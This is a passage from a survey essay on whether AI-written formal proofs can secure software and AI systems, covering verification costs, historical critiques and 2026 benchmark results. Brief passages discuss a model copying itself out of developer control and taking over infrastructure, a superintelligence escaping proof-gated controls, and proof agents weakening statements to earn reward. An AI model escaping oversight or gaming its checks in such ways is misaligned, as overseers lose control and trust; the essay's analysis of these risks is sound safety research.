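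Whether proofs give defenders an advantage also depends on what they cost. *please measure verification burden* proposes testing whether defenders can afford to verify a system faster than attackers can break it, and asks researchers to publish the cost of their proofs.

### Which programs to verify first

The most cautious cost estimate comes from *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. The limited data suggest that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, which grows with the square of the length of the specification, which in turn grows roughly in proportion to the code. With seL4 as the reference point, rounded to 10,000 lines, a program of n lines would need about

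20 × (n / 10,000)² / k person-years,

where k is the speed-up from AI. Because of the square, a tenfold speed-up increases the size of program that a given budget can cover only about threefold. Linux has about 40 million lines and would take 320 million person-years by hand.

The post therefore recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. The table applies the formula to its five candidates.

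| Program | What it does | Lines of code | Person-years by hand | Person-years with a 100-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | runs virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| zlib | compresses data | 55,000 | 600 | 6 |
| libcurl | transfers data over the internet | 149,000 | 4,400 | 44 |
| KVM | runs virtual machines on Linux | 150,000 | 4,500 | 45 |
| SQLite | stores data in phones and browsers | 156,000 | 4,900 | 49 |

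The post describes speed-ups of 3 to 10 times as most plausible over the next few years, based on evidence up to 2025. The CertiRocq developer's speed-up, from several months to four days, was already larger, but it is only one case.

The square in the formula is also open to doubt, because it relies largely on data from seL4, where many invariants connect distant parts of the system. If engineers can split a program into ten equal parts, each of which relies only on the specifications of the others, the formula gives a tenth of the cost. De Moura expects verified components to fit together in this way, and would start with cryptography, because everything else relies on it. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* is less optimistic. Most verified systems are isolated from one another, and engineers still have to build ways of connecting proofs across languages and tools.

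Making proofs easy to produce doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the verified program. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, but few people adopted it, partly because applications written for OpenSSL would have needed rewriting. Verified software is also hard to fund. De Moura calls each verified open-source component a permanent public good, and everyone benefits from a public good whether or not they contribute.

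For old software, it may not be clear what to prove. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to pay for mass-produced verified replacements, because much of what users expect from the originals is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, if anywhere. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala replies in the comments that this won't matter much in the long term. He argues that AI could redesign a whole nuclear plant around a simpler specification, such as producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing what one of its old control programs was meant to do. That might be right eventually, but it doesn't help with the software that hospitals and banks run now.

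### Where this leaves AI models

None of this requires a proof about an AI model. In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Dougherty (2025) calls verifying the trained network itself a "nonstarter" because the proofs would require too many resources for anything like a current model. Dougherty also rejects writing human values into a specification, since a capable system would exploit any errors in it. Even a correct proof about ordinary software leaves some attacks possible, such as reading secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Dougherty therefore treats proof as one of several layers of defence.

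Critics say that this does not address the hardest problem. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes using AI to build verified tools and software, but says that "it's not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". Proponents mostly agree. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* says that formal methods do not solve AI safety in general, and claims only that they would reduce the short-term danger from AI-assisted hacking.

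Dougherty answers that other safety work depends on ordinary software. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI told Dougherty that their survival plan relied heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked for help making sure it wasn't broken. Secure infrastructure is worth having anyway, but a very capable AI could justify spending far more on it. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control, a well-defended power grid might make it harder for the model to take over. Similar methods could also make it harder to steal a model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that use formally verified protocols to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The drawbacks are fixed software and limited connectivity.

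These are good reasons to want verified software, but they apply only to harm that involves breaking into computer systems. A model could still persuade people to help it, or misuse access that its owners gave it, without exploiting a software bug.

Dougherty goes further and proposes that an AI system should affect the world only through code that it has proved to meet a specification set by its overseers. Dougherty thinks a superintelligent system could probably escape even this arrangement, and is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. The formalizations of 2026 suggest that the prediction about writing proofs was sound, but they don't show how much time is left to use those proofs before AI becomes that dangerous.

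## The case that proving was never the main obstacle

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI and of verified software agree that verification stayed rare because proofs took too much labour. A third group thinks the hard parts are deciding what to prove and knowing what a proof implies about a real machine. If they are right, faster provers will leave most of the difficulty unsolved. Versions of this argument go back to the 1970s.

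### Why people believe theorems

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians come to trust a result. A published proof is not enough. Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, reached contradictory results about the same kind of object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's.

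Trust in a theorem comes from what happens after its proof is written. The author explains the proof to colleagues, and referees read it. Other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, simplify it, generalise it and use it in other fields. An error would probably surface during this process.

Program proofs get no such attention, because they are long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer has to take the proof on faith, and still doesn't know the limits within which the program will work or what happens beyond them.

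"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) predicted that the "message will never read 'VERIFIED'" and that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question. The verified seL4 kernel and CompCert compiler refuted the first prediction, and autonomous formalization has refuted the second.

Machine checking also answers much of the argument about reading. A kernel would have caught Kempe's mistake, because it was in a proof. If both groups of topologists had formalized their work, at least one would have failed to finish, or they would have discovered that their definitions differed. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without reading it.

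But readers do more than check steps. Friedman's essay on Proofs and Prompts draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until forced to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's objections to individual steps, but only someone who knows what the program is for can object that its specification leaves something out.

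So the 1979 argument now applies to statements instead of proofs. Mathematicians handle this well because many of them use and check the same definitions, such as Mathlib's. Some specifications get similar scrutiny, such as the rules of the C language, which every C compiler has to follow. Most business software doesn't get that scrutiny. De Millo and colleagues cite the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for uphill and downhill. Few people would read a formal specification of that payroll, and nobody could reuse it.

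They also point out that software keeps changing, and that a proof may not carry over to a program that differs by one line. This was a strong objection when a proof took years. An AI system can now redo the proof after each change, as long as the specification stays the same. But when the railway adds a pay rate, someone has to change the specification too.

In a *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited the paper with excellent observations but thought it drew some wrong conclusions. He objected that it offered only two choices, sensible engineering with no verification or an unrealistic kind of verification that only naive advocates wanted. His criticism has held up, since people who verify software also test it. The paper's warning about trusting proofs too much has also held up. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, made no special provision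 for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. Engineers who trust a proof that much may remove safeguards that would have limited the damage when an assumption failed.

### A proof is about an abstract program

By the 1980s, people had been proving small programs correct for decades. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates one such proof by Alan Turing to 1948. McCarthy took the title from a 1988 paper by the philosopher James Fetzer, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which argued that such proofs are never about a physical machine.

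If we treat a program as an abstract object with exact rules for what each instruction does, logic can establish what follows from those rules. But the program runs on a physical computer, and only observation can show whether the chip adds two numbers when it executes an "add" instruction. Engineers can improve the system model, for example by including the 32-bit limit that broke the sorting routine, but the model is still only a description, and the chip might overheat or have a manufacturing defect.

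Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, recalls the paper as claiming that program verification is impossible and that the US government should stop funding it. Ladkin refutes the first claim in a few lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and some specifications are always true, such as "the output is 5 or it is not 5". Every program satisfies this one, even when running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step, so verification is possible.

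However, the refutation works only because any behavior of the machine satisfies this specification. If the specification required the output to be 5, the proof would need an assumption about the hardware, and Fetzer's point would apply again.

Fetzer denied holding the extreme view and told a critic online that he had "consistently maintained" that program verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics. When a surveyor applies mathematics to calculate the area of a field, for example, the answer is only as good as the measurements of its sides. On this reading, Fetzer's argument limits what a proof establishes but doesn't refute verification. The seL4 team accepts the same limit when it assumes that the hardware works correctly. That assumption is fairly safe because chips, unlike viruses or people, are designed and tested to behave like their abstract descriptions.

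### The objection from undecidability

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains and answers a version of this argument by Alfonseca and colleagues. Their argument rests on a 1953 result by Henry Gordon Rice and on the older result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

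Suppose a safety checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. Take any program P and build a new program that

1. runs P, and
2. does something unsafe as soon as P stops.

If P itself does nothing unsafe, the new program is unsafe exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore be used to find out whether any such P stops, which is impossible. So no such checker exists.

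The argument is valid, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program. CSER replies that engineers need to understand only particular programs, which they can write to be easy to analyse. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. De Millo and colleagues had relied on a similar result, that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in a simple theory would have to fill the observable universe. This result doesn't prevent anyone from proving the formulas they care about.

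Proof-carrying code avoids the problem by running only programs that come with a valid proof. This rule blocks every program that violates the specification, but it also blocks safe programs for which nobody has found a proof. We lose the useful work those programs would have done, and we can't infer from Rice's theorem how much that is.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation. CSER answers that developers could build one that doesn't. Today's coding agents constantly write and run new programs, but developers can require a proof for each program before it runs. Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to a plan that runs only programs with proofs. It is harder to decide what those proofs would have to cover.

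### Proofs about the physical world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) examines how wide the gap between proof and reality would be for the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

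Biology is much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted design software to withhold any DNA design that had not been proven safe for people. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on a human body would require simulating both over a period of years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about a real one to start from. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the DNA proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

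A useful proof may not need a full simulation. In reply to Dickson, Omohundro suggested that a DNA synthesizer should accept only sequences that an approved body has digitally signed. Engineers would then only have to prove that the machine cannot run unsigned sequences and that it erases its cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. These are claims about electronics, which are much easier to specify. But a committee or a database still has to decide which sequences to sign, and the protection against harmful DNA depends on those decisions being right.

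Omohundro also described the aim as protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, and said that working out which DNA sequences are safe was not among the early targets. This aim is much narrower than what the 2023 paper promised, and close to the case for verified software. Even achieving it would not prevent all digital harm. A commenter who favours proof-carrying code pointed out that although a programmer can prove a program resistant to attack, they can't prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. That would require a system model of every computer the program might contact.

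Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed the goal, because Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a bound on the probability of harm, which need not be zero. Dickson replied that the bound would have to be very close to zero to be interesting. Dickson is right about cases where someone is trying to cause harm. If a synthesizer lets a pathogen through 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

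In an exchange about bridges, Omohundro noted that engineers build millions of safe ones by following precise rules. He proposed that people could write those rules in Lean, let AI design the bridge, and require a proof that the design follows the rules. Another commenter replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out.

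This is a serious problem for guaranteed safe AI, because a proof removes the need to trust the designer only if the rules cover everything that could go wrong. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that consider everything a given class of adversary could do, but nobody has yet written the rules such proofs would need for bridges.

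People are harder to model than bridges. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the approach for AI systems that might be able to exploit the psychology of anyone who deals with them directly. A critic asked how anyone would specify that, or build a cautious world model of human psychology. In the water tank example, a world model that allows any amount of rain is cautious, but then nobody can prove any controller safe. A world model in which people might react to a message in any way would be useless for the same reason.

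Dickson also expected AI's help with modelling to come too late, because AGI would by definition match human experts, who had already spent millions of hours on these problems. This argument underrates what large numbers of fast agents can do, as the Fermat run showed. But the agents in that run had a proof assistant that immediately rejected every bad step. Researchers have to test a model of the immune system against slow experiments, and a model that passes may still fail on a new virus.

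### A bet on a lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that would advance its agenda, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet against it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

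Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, at the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design for a lock that cannot be mechanically picked, or if fewer than three copies of the lock exist. The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys. If the locks exist, experts who have seen the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if somebody succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.

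Proving that a lock can't be picked requires a definition of picking, though not a world model of biology or psychology. One commenter asked whether using an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as picking. Another argued that any definition would have unanticipated holes, and that finding a good definition was a large part of the difficulty.

Goldhaber later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. Omohundro declined to bet, saying that the projects should happen, not that they would. If Goldhaber loses because nobody built the lock, that will be little evidence about whether such a lock is possible, but it would count against the agenda's ability to get physical projects started.

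### Where the work goes when proofs are cheap

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) take a milder view. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software, and they welcome AI-written proofs. In their opening example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs.

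A flawed system model can still help find bugs, since an engineer can check each reported bug against the code, but it is not enough to show that no bugs remain. If an AI writes the system model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, errors in either can go unnoticed.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from SysMoBench, a benchmark for system models. Its developers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping several copies of data in agreement. Claude produced essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code, so any proof based on it would have applied to the paper's version of Raft rather than etcd's. Studies also find that AI models often write specifications that don't match what was intended. An AI agent that is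 rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

De Millo and colleagues raised a related problem in 1979. They argued that checking a program against a specification is worthwhile only if the two come from independent sources, and that engineers routinely adjust each to fit the other. If one AI system writes both, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed.

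Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code by fixed rules, ideally with a verified translator, to connect it to the system model. Correcting a faulty rule then corrects every translation that used it. It takes less work to run the program and the system model on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some errors but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. Engineers also have to choose what to prove. For a queue that several processes share, they must decide whether items come out in the order they went in and whether the computer can run out of memory, because the theorem depends on both.

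According to the seL4 team's own figures, the proof of seL4 took far more labour than the specification, even allowing for later changes. So for at least one important program, proving was the main obstacle. This is evidence against Tolmach and Klaus's further claim that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered, but it fits their broader claim that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. The stronger claim, that proving was never the obstacle, is more plausible for harmful DNA or manipulation, where nobody has a system model good enough to give a prover.

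### The facts in dispute

The three views give different answers to five questions that evidence could at least partly settle.

| Question | Guaranteed safe AI | Verified software | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people write and check specifications for real systems? | Yes, increasingly, with AI drafting and criticising them | Yes, for much infrastructure, such as compilers and cryptography | Only for a minority, because most are long, peculiar and always changing |
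| Do AI-written specifications and system models match what they stand for? | They can, if people audit them | They can, if people review the specification | Often not, and a finished proof can hide the mismatch |
| Can a small checker be trusted with proofs from an untrusted AI system? | Yes, and the whole plan depends on it | Yes | Mostly granted for the sake of argument |
| How much of the physical world can a system model cover? | Enough for useful risk bounds in safety-critical fields | Computers, and little else for now | Rough approximations over short periods |
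| What can anyone prove about a powerful AI system? | That its outputs, or code extracted from it, meet a safety specification | Properties of the software around it, but not of the trained network | Little that bears on the most serious dangers |

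## How theorems and programs differ as things to prove

Most of the evidence that proofs have become easy to produce comes from mathematics. Whether the same will happen for proofs about software depends on how much they have in common with mathematical proofs. Lean checks both in the same way, but statements about programs look different, rest on different definitions and often need different proof techniques.

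### Statements and definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but its proof took 13 million lines. Statements about programs are often long, and they are hard to prove because of their detail. Many verification tools turn a program and its specification into a set of separate claims, called verification conditions, which together imply that the program is correct. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan et al., 2026) collects 600 of these conditions, half of them from C code such as the Linux scheduler. On average, each condition contains 583 basic terms and 11 uses of "for every" or "there exists".

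A small function shows where the length comes from. It reverses the digits of a whole number stored in 32 bits, so that 472 becomes 274, and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit. A mathematician would see one case here, but a proof about the program has to cover several:

- The number may be negative, so the program has to remove the sign and put it back.
- The result may be too large. Reversing 1,999,999,999 gives 9,999,999,991, and the limit is 2,147,483,647.
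- The number may be −2,147,483,648, whose sign the program can't flip, because 2,147,483,648 is over the limit too.

None of these is hard, but an error in any of them makes the program wrong.

Proving a program correct can also require deep mathematics. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that completing two of these tasks would require settling open problems. One was the Collatz conjecture, that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd n with 3n + 1.

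Proofs about programs also depend on more definitions and lemmas, many of them specific to one project. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, compared 500 theorems from 23 software verification projects with PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. The average PutnamBench problem uses about three definitions or lemmas from shared libraries and none written specially for it. The average software theorem depends, directly or through other definitions, on 11 library items and 38 that exist only in its own project. AI models failed more often when these dependencies formed long chains.

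Mathlib isn't perfectly stable either, and *LAMP* (2026) notes that provers trained on a fixed version can fail when its lemmas are renamed. Large mathematical projects also build up their own material, and competition problems don't test whether provers can work with it. The agents in the Fermat run had to find and reuse thousands of their own intermediate theorems, so unfamiliar definitions alone don't prevent provers from verifying software.

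### Changes, missing arguments and bugs

A theorem stays the same once it is stated, but a program may need a new proof each time engineers edit it. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) measured the cost on 849 functions and lemmas from real systems written in the programming language Rust. Using Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $13.65 for each. The researchers doubted that developers would pay tens or hundreds of dollars every time they edited a function. By October 2026, proofs about simpler Rust programs cost about a dollar each, so this objection is weakening for small functions.

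Definitions in formal mathematics can also change while people are still working them out. Galois describes trying to prove that an operation was associative, meaning that the grouping of its inputs doesn't matter. The claim was false because of the data type chosen earlier, and fixing the problem meant rewriting several definitions and proofs. Claude Code managed the rewrite on its second attempt, under close supervision. An AI model trained only to prove one given theorem at a time would have been little help.

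People who formalize a famous theorem usually have a written proof to follow, as the agents in the Fermat run did. Programmers may know why their code works, but they rarely write the argument down. Yang and colleagues tested how much an outline helps, using 460 of their tasks for which human experts had split the proof into lemmas. Given the lemma statements but not their proofs, Opus 4.5 proved 92% of the tasks. Without the statements it still proved 87%, but the average cost rose about fourfold, to $52. On the hardest project, a set of controllers for Kubernetes (a system that manages programs across many computers), it proved only 41% without the lemmas, at $96 per task.

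Mathematicians also tend to formalize theorems they already believe, whereas a program may contain a bug that makes the desired statement false, as the seL4 team often found. A prover that looks only for proofs can't distinguish a false statement from a difficult one, so some systems also try to disprove the statement. A disproof can be as useful to an engineer as a proof, because it identifies something to fix. One of these systems disproved nine of the 600 conditions that Xu and colleagues had translated from already verified projects, though they had warned that translation errors might make some conditions unprovable. In an earlier experiment by Sosso and colleagues, AI provers exposed 23 faulty tasks in two benchmarks. Six of the repairs fixed the program and nine fixed the logic of the specification.

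### Loop invariants

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't follow every pass separately. Instead, it uses a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the loop starts and after each pass. This is a form of mathematical induction, but the prover has to work out which fact to use.

The digit-reversing function contains such a loop. For a positive number x, it keeps the digits still to be processed in cur and the result so far in res. It starts with cur = x and res = 0. While cur is not 0, it repeats two steps:

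- res becomes 10 × res + (the last digit of cur)
- cur loses its last digit

For x = 472, the pair (cur, res) goes from (472, 0) to (47, 2), (4, 27) and finally (0, 274). At every stage, writing res and then the digits of cur backwards gives the answer: 2 followed by 74, then 27 followed by 4. That is the invariant. To state it exactly, define a function rev by

rev(0, r) = r, and rev(c, r) = rev(⌊c/10⌋, 10r + c mod 10) when c > 0,

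where ⌊c/10⌋ is c without its last digit and c mod 10 is that digit. The correct answer is R = rev(x, 0), and the invariant is rev(cur, res) = R. The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because cur = x and res = 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. The new values of cur and res are exactly those on the right-hand side of the definition, so rev(cur, res) doesn't change.
3. When the loop stops, cur = 0. So R = rev(0, res) = res, and the program has the right answer.

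The loop must stop, because cur gets smaller on every pass. In the full specification, rev also returns 0 if the number grows too large, and the program returns 0 at the same point.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes, adding some 150 lines of Lean. The model could not access the published proof, which uses nearly the same invariant, but may have seen it in training. The specification also made the task easier, because rev follows the same steps as the loop.

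Invariants for whole systems are harder to find, because the property people want is often too weak to guarantee that it will still hold after the next step. Suppose a program repeatedly adds d to x, and we want x never to be negative. Knowing that x ≥ 0 now isn't enough, since d might be negative. The proof needs the stronger invariant that x ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0. A real system may need dozens of these extra conditions, and Yang and colleagues say this is why models struggled with the Kubernetes controllers.

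Loops account for less of the proof in real systems than in benchmarks. In the systems that Yang and colleagues studied, human experts wrote an average of 54 lines of proof per task, and only about one of those lines stated a loop invariant. In one older benchmark of small programs, loop invariants made up 64% of the proof.

### Separation logic and refinement

Mathematical objects don't change when someone uses them, but a program can overwrite its memory. In a linked list, for example, each item stores the address of the next. To add an item at the end, the program changes the address stored in the last item. Any other list that shares that last item also grows, even though the code refers only to the first list.

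Separation logic deals with this by letting a statement say which memory it is about. The formula P ∗ Q means that P holds for one part of memory and Q for another part that doesn't overlap with it. This justifies the frame rule:

if running a program takes memory from P to Q, then it takes memory from P ∗ R to Q ∗ R, for any R about memory the program doesn't touch.

So a programmer who has proved that the append function works on one list can conclude that it leaves every separate list alone.

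These proofs need a lot of text. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe an append function whose 16 lines of C need 34 lines of annotation. They asked AI models to annotate 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier based on separation logic, and 31.4% of the results passed. Of the errors they examined, 94% came from gaps in knowledge of VeriFast's syntax and memory rules, and few came from faulty general logic. This suggests that training and feedback could fix most of them.

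Rust avoids much of this work. Its rules guarantee that while one part of a program is changing a value, no other part can read or change it. Tools can therefore translate the program into functions that take values and return new ones, so the Lean proof doesn't involve memory addresses. Good results on Rust may not carry over to C code that manages memory by hand.

Refinement proves that a complicated program does only what a simpler description allows, as in the seL4 proof. Suppose a program stores a queue in eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and reuses them in a circle. The simpler description is a list of items. The two match when item i of the list, counting from 0, is in slot (h + i) mod 8, where h is the slot of the first item. Removing the first item deletes it from the list and increases h by one. The old item i + 1 becomes item i, and it is still in the right slot because (h + 1) +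 i = h + (i + 1). After checking that every operation preserves the match, the prover can reason about the list instead of the slots. A mathematician who replaces one representation with an equivalent one does something similar, but rarely has to check dozens of operations.

### Do provers trained on mathematics work on programs?

At the start of 2026, skill at proving mathematical theorems did not seem to carry over to programs. Xu and colleagues tested two AI models, both trained to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, on verification conditions, the statements that must be proved to verify a program. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved 55.5% of miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, at the first attempt, but it proved only 1.7% of the verification conditions. Goedel-Prover-V2 had reached 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, but it proved only 2.2% of the conditions with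 eight attempts at each. Both models received the statement, the definitions and any earlier lemmas, but no error messages from Lean. Sledgehammer, an older tool that combines conventional solvers, proved 18% of the same conditions in Isabelle.

The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two fields, because miniF2F is easy. On PutnamBench, the same two models solved only about 7% and 13% of the problems. The length of the conditions also seems to have hurt their performance. More than 64% of Goedel-Prover-V2's attempts degenerated into repeating meaningless steps.

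Other provers did much better once they received Lean's error messages and could try again. Sosso and colleagues compared several on correct tasks from CLEVER and from VERINA, another benchmark of small Lean programs. Each prover got the program and its specification, but no plain-language description.

| Prover | How it worked | CLEVER (32 tasks) | VERINA (183 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | trained on formal proofs, one attempt without feedback | 7 | 34 |
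| Aristotle | built for olympiad mathematics, searches with Lean's feedback | 28 | 132 |
| Claude Code | general coding agent with Lean tools | 31 | 136 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Code with extra search tools | 32 | 159 |

Aristotle, which had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came close to a general coding agent here. It also did well on code with many project-specific definitions. On 100 VeriSoftBench tasks compatible with its version of Mathlib, Aristotle solved 69% and the general model Gemini 3 Pro solved 65%. Both received the earlier lemmas from the same file, which made the tasks easier. So a system built for mathematics can verify programs, and the failures of early 2026 probably had as much to do with the lack of feedback as with the subject.

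*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison so far, because it reports results for one prover on both theorems and programs. The prover, EasyProver, uses Anthropic's model Fable 5 with no further training. It splits a problem into lemmas, gives them to other copies of itself and tests many proof steps at once. The next table compares its results with earlier ones, including those of Goedel-Code-Prover, a system trained specifically to verify code. It also includes the result of Serbanuta and colleagues on VeriContest, a benchmark of competition programs in Rust.

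| Benchmark | Earlier score | Score in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (mathematics) | 13%, Goedel-Prover-V2 | 99.6%, EasyProver |
| Verification conditions | 3%, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with eight attempts | 99.5%, EasyProver |
| VERINA | 69%, Goedel-Code-Prover | 100%, EasyProver |
| CLEVER | 54%, Goedel-Code-Prover | 79%, EasyProver |
| VeriContest | 14%, GPT-5.5 with one attempt | 100%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

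EasyProver's scores on the three program benchmarks count disproofs as well as proofs, and its CLEVER score covers the 143 tasks that work in a recent version of Lean. The earlier provers were weaker and most had less help, so the table doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. But the low scores from 2025 and early 2026 are now out of date. So are the original scores on the vericoding benchmark, a 2025 collection that includes VERINA. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that nine models together originally solved 25.4% of the collection's VERINA tasks.

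EasyProver did much worse on a new set of tasks called AEGIS. To create AEGIS, Ganguly and colleagues had AI write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated them into Lean and had AI write statements about them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. The researchers attribute the difficulty to details such as fixed-size numbers, possible failures and machine-generated loops.

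VeriContest casts doubt on that explanation. Its programs are also puzzle solutions in Rust, and Serbanuta and colleagues translated them into Lean with a version of the same tool. Yet Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median cost of $1.20. More time is unlikely to explain the difference, because nine in ten proofs took less than nine minutes. A more likely reason is that experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications and every program already had a proof in another system. The AEGIS statements had neither advantage. Ganguly and colleagues filtered out those with easily found counterexamples, but some of the rest may still be false. Running one prover on both sets, and having people examine the unproved statements, would show how much the quality of the statements matters.

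Results on real systems are more mixed. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 proved 94% of tasks when it had the experts' lemmas. It did about as well on Atmosphere, an operating system that was not yet public when the model was trained. On the full VeriSoftBench, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41% of tasks when given exactly the project material that the human proof used, and 35% when given as much of the project as would fit. Newer models have since overtaken both, and these are the tests most worth repeating.

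### What would settle the question

None of these results shows that skill at mathematics causes skill at verifying programs. General models learn from large amounts of both mathematics and code, so they may have learned the two skills separately. *Lean Refactor* (2026) offers some evidence that the skills may overlap, though only for shortening proofs, which is easier than finding them. Its method for shortening proofs of competition problems also shortened AI-written proofs for VERINA by an average of 53.5%, and proofs about differential equations by 35.3%.

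To test directly whether skill at proving theorems transfers to verifying programs, researchers could start with two copies of one model. One would get extra training on formal mathematics, and the other would get the same amount on ordinary text and code. Neither copy's extra training would include formal proofs about programs. Both would then try to verify unpublished programs with the same tools and budget. If the copy trained on mathematics did clearly better, the skill would have transferred.

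Engineers care more about whether the skill is enough than about where it comes from. The decisive test for them would use a large system that the model has never seen, with a specification that experts have checked but no lemmas. The model would have to break the main claim into parts, find the invariants and repair its proofs as developers changed the code. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break down the main claim for a whole project. If a current model could do all of this at a cost that developers would pay after every release, the progress in mathematics would have carried over to software. If it still succeeded on single functions but not on the whole system, people would still have to design the proof, and cheap proving would save them much less work.

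## What AI-written proofs about real software have established

In 2026 several teams had AI agents work on programs that people use, rather than on small benchmark tasks prepared in advance, and published machine-checked proofs about those programs. The proofs vary widely in strength. Some show only that a program never crashes when used in one way, while others show that it produces the right output.

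The largest project is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds verification tools. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use for common jobs, such as compressing data or reading a file format. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

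### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

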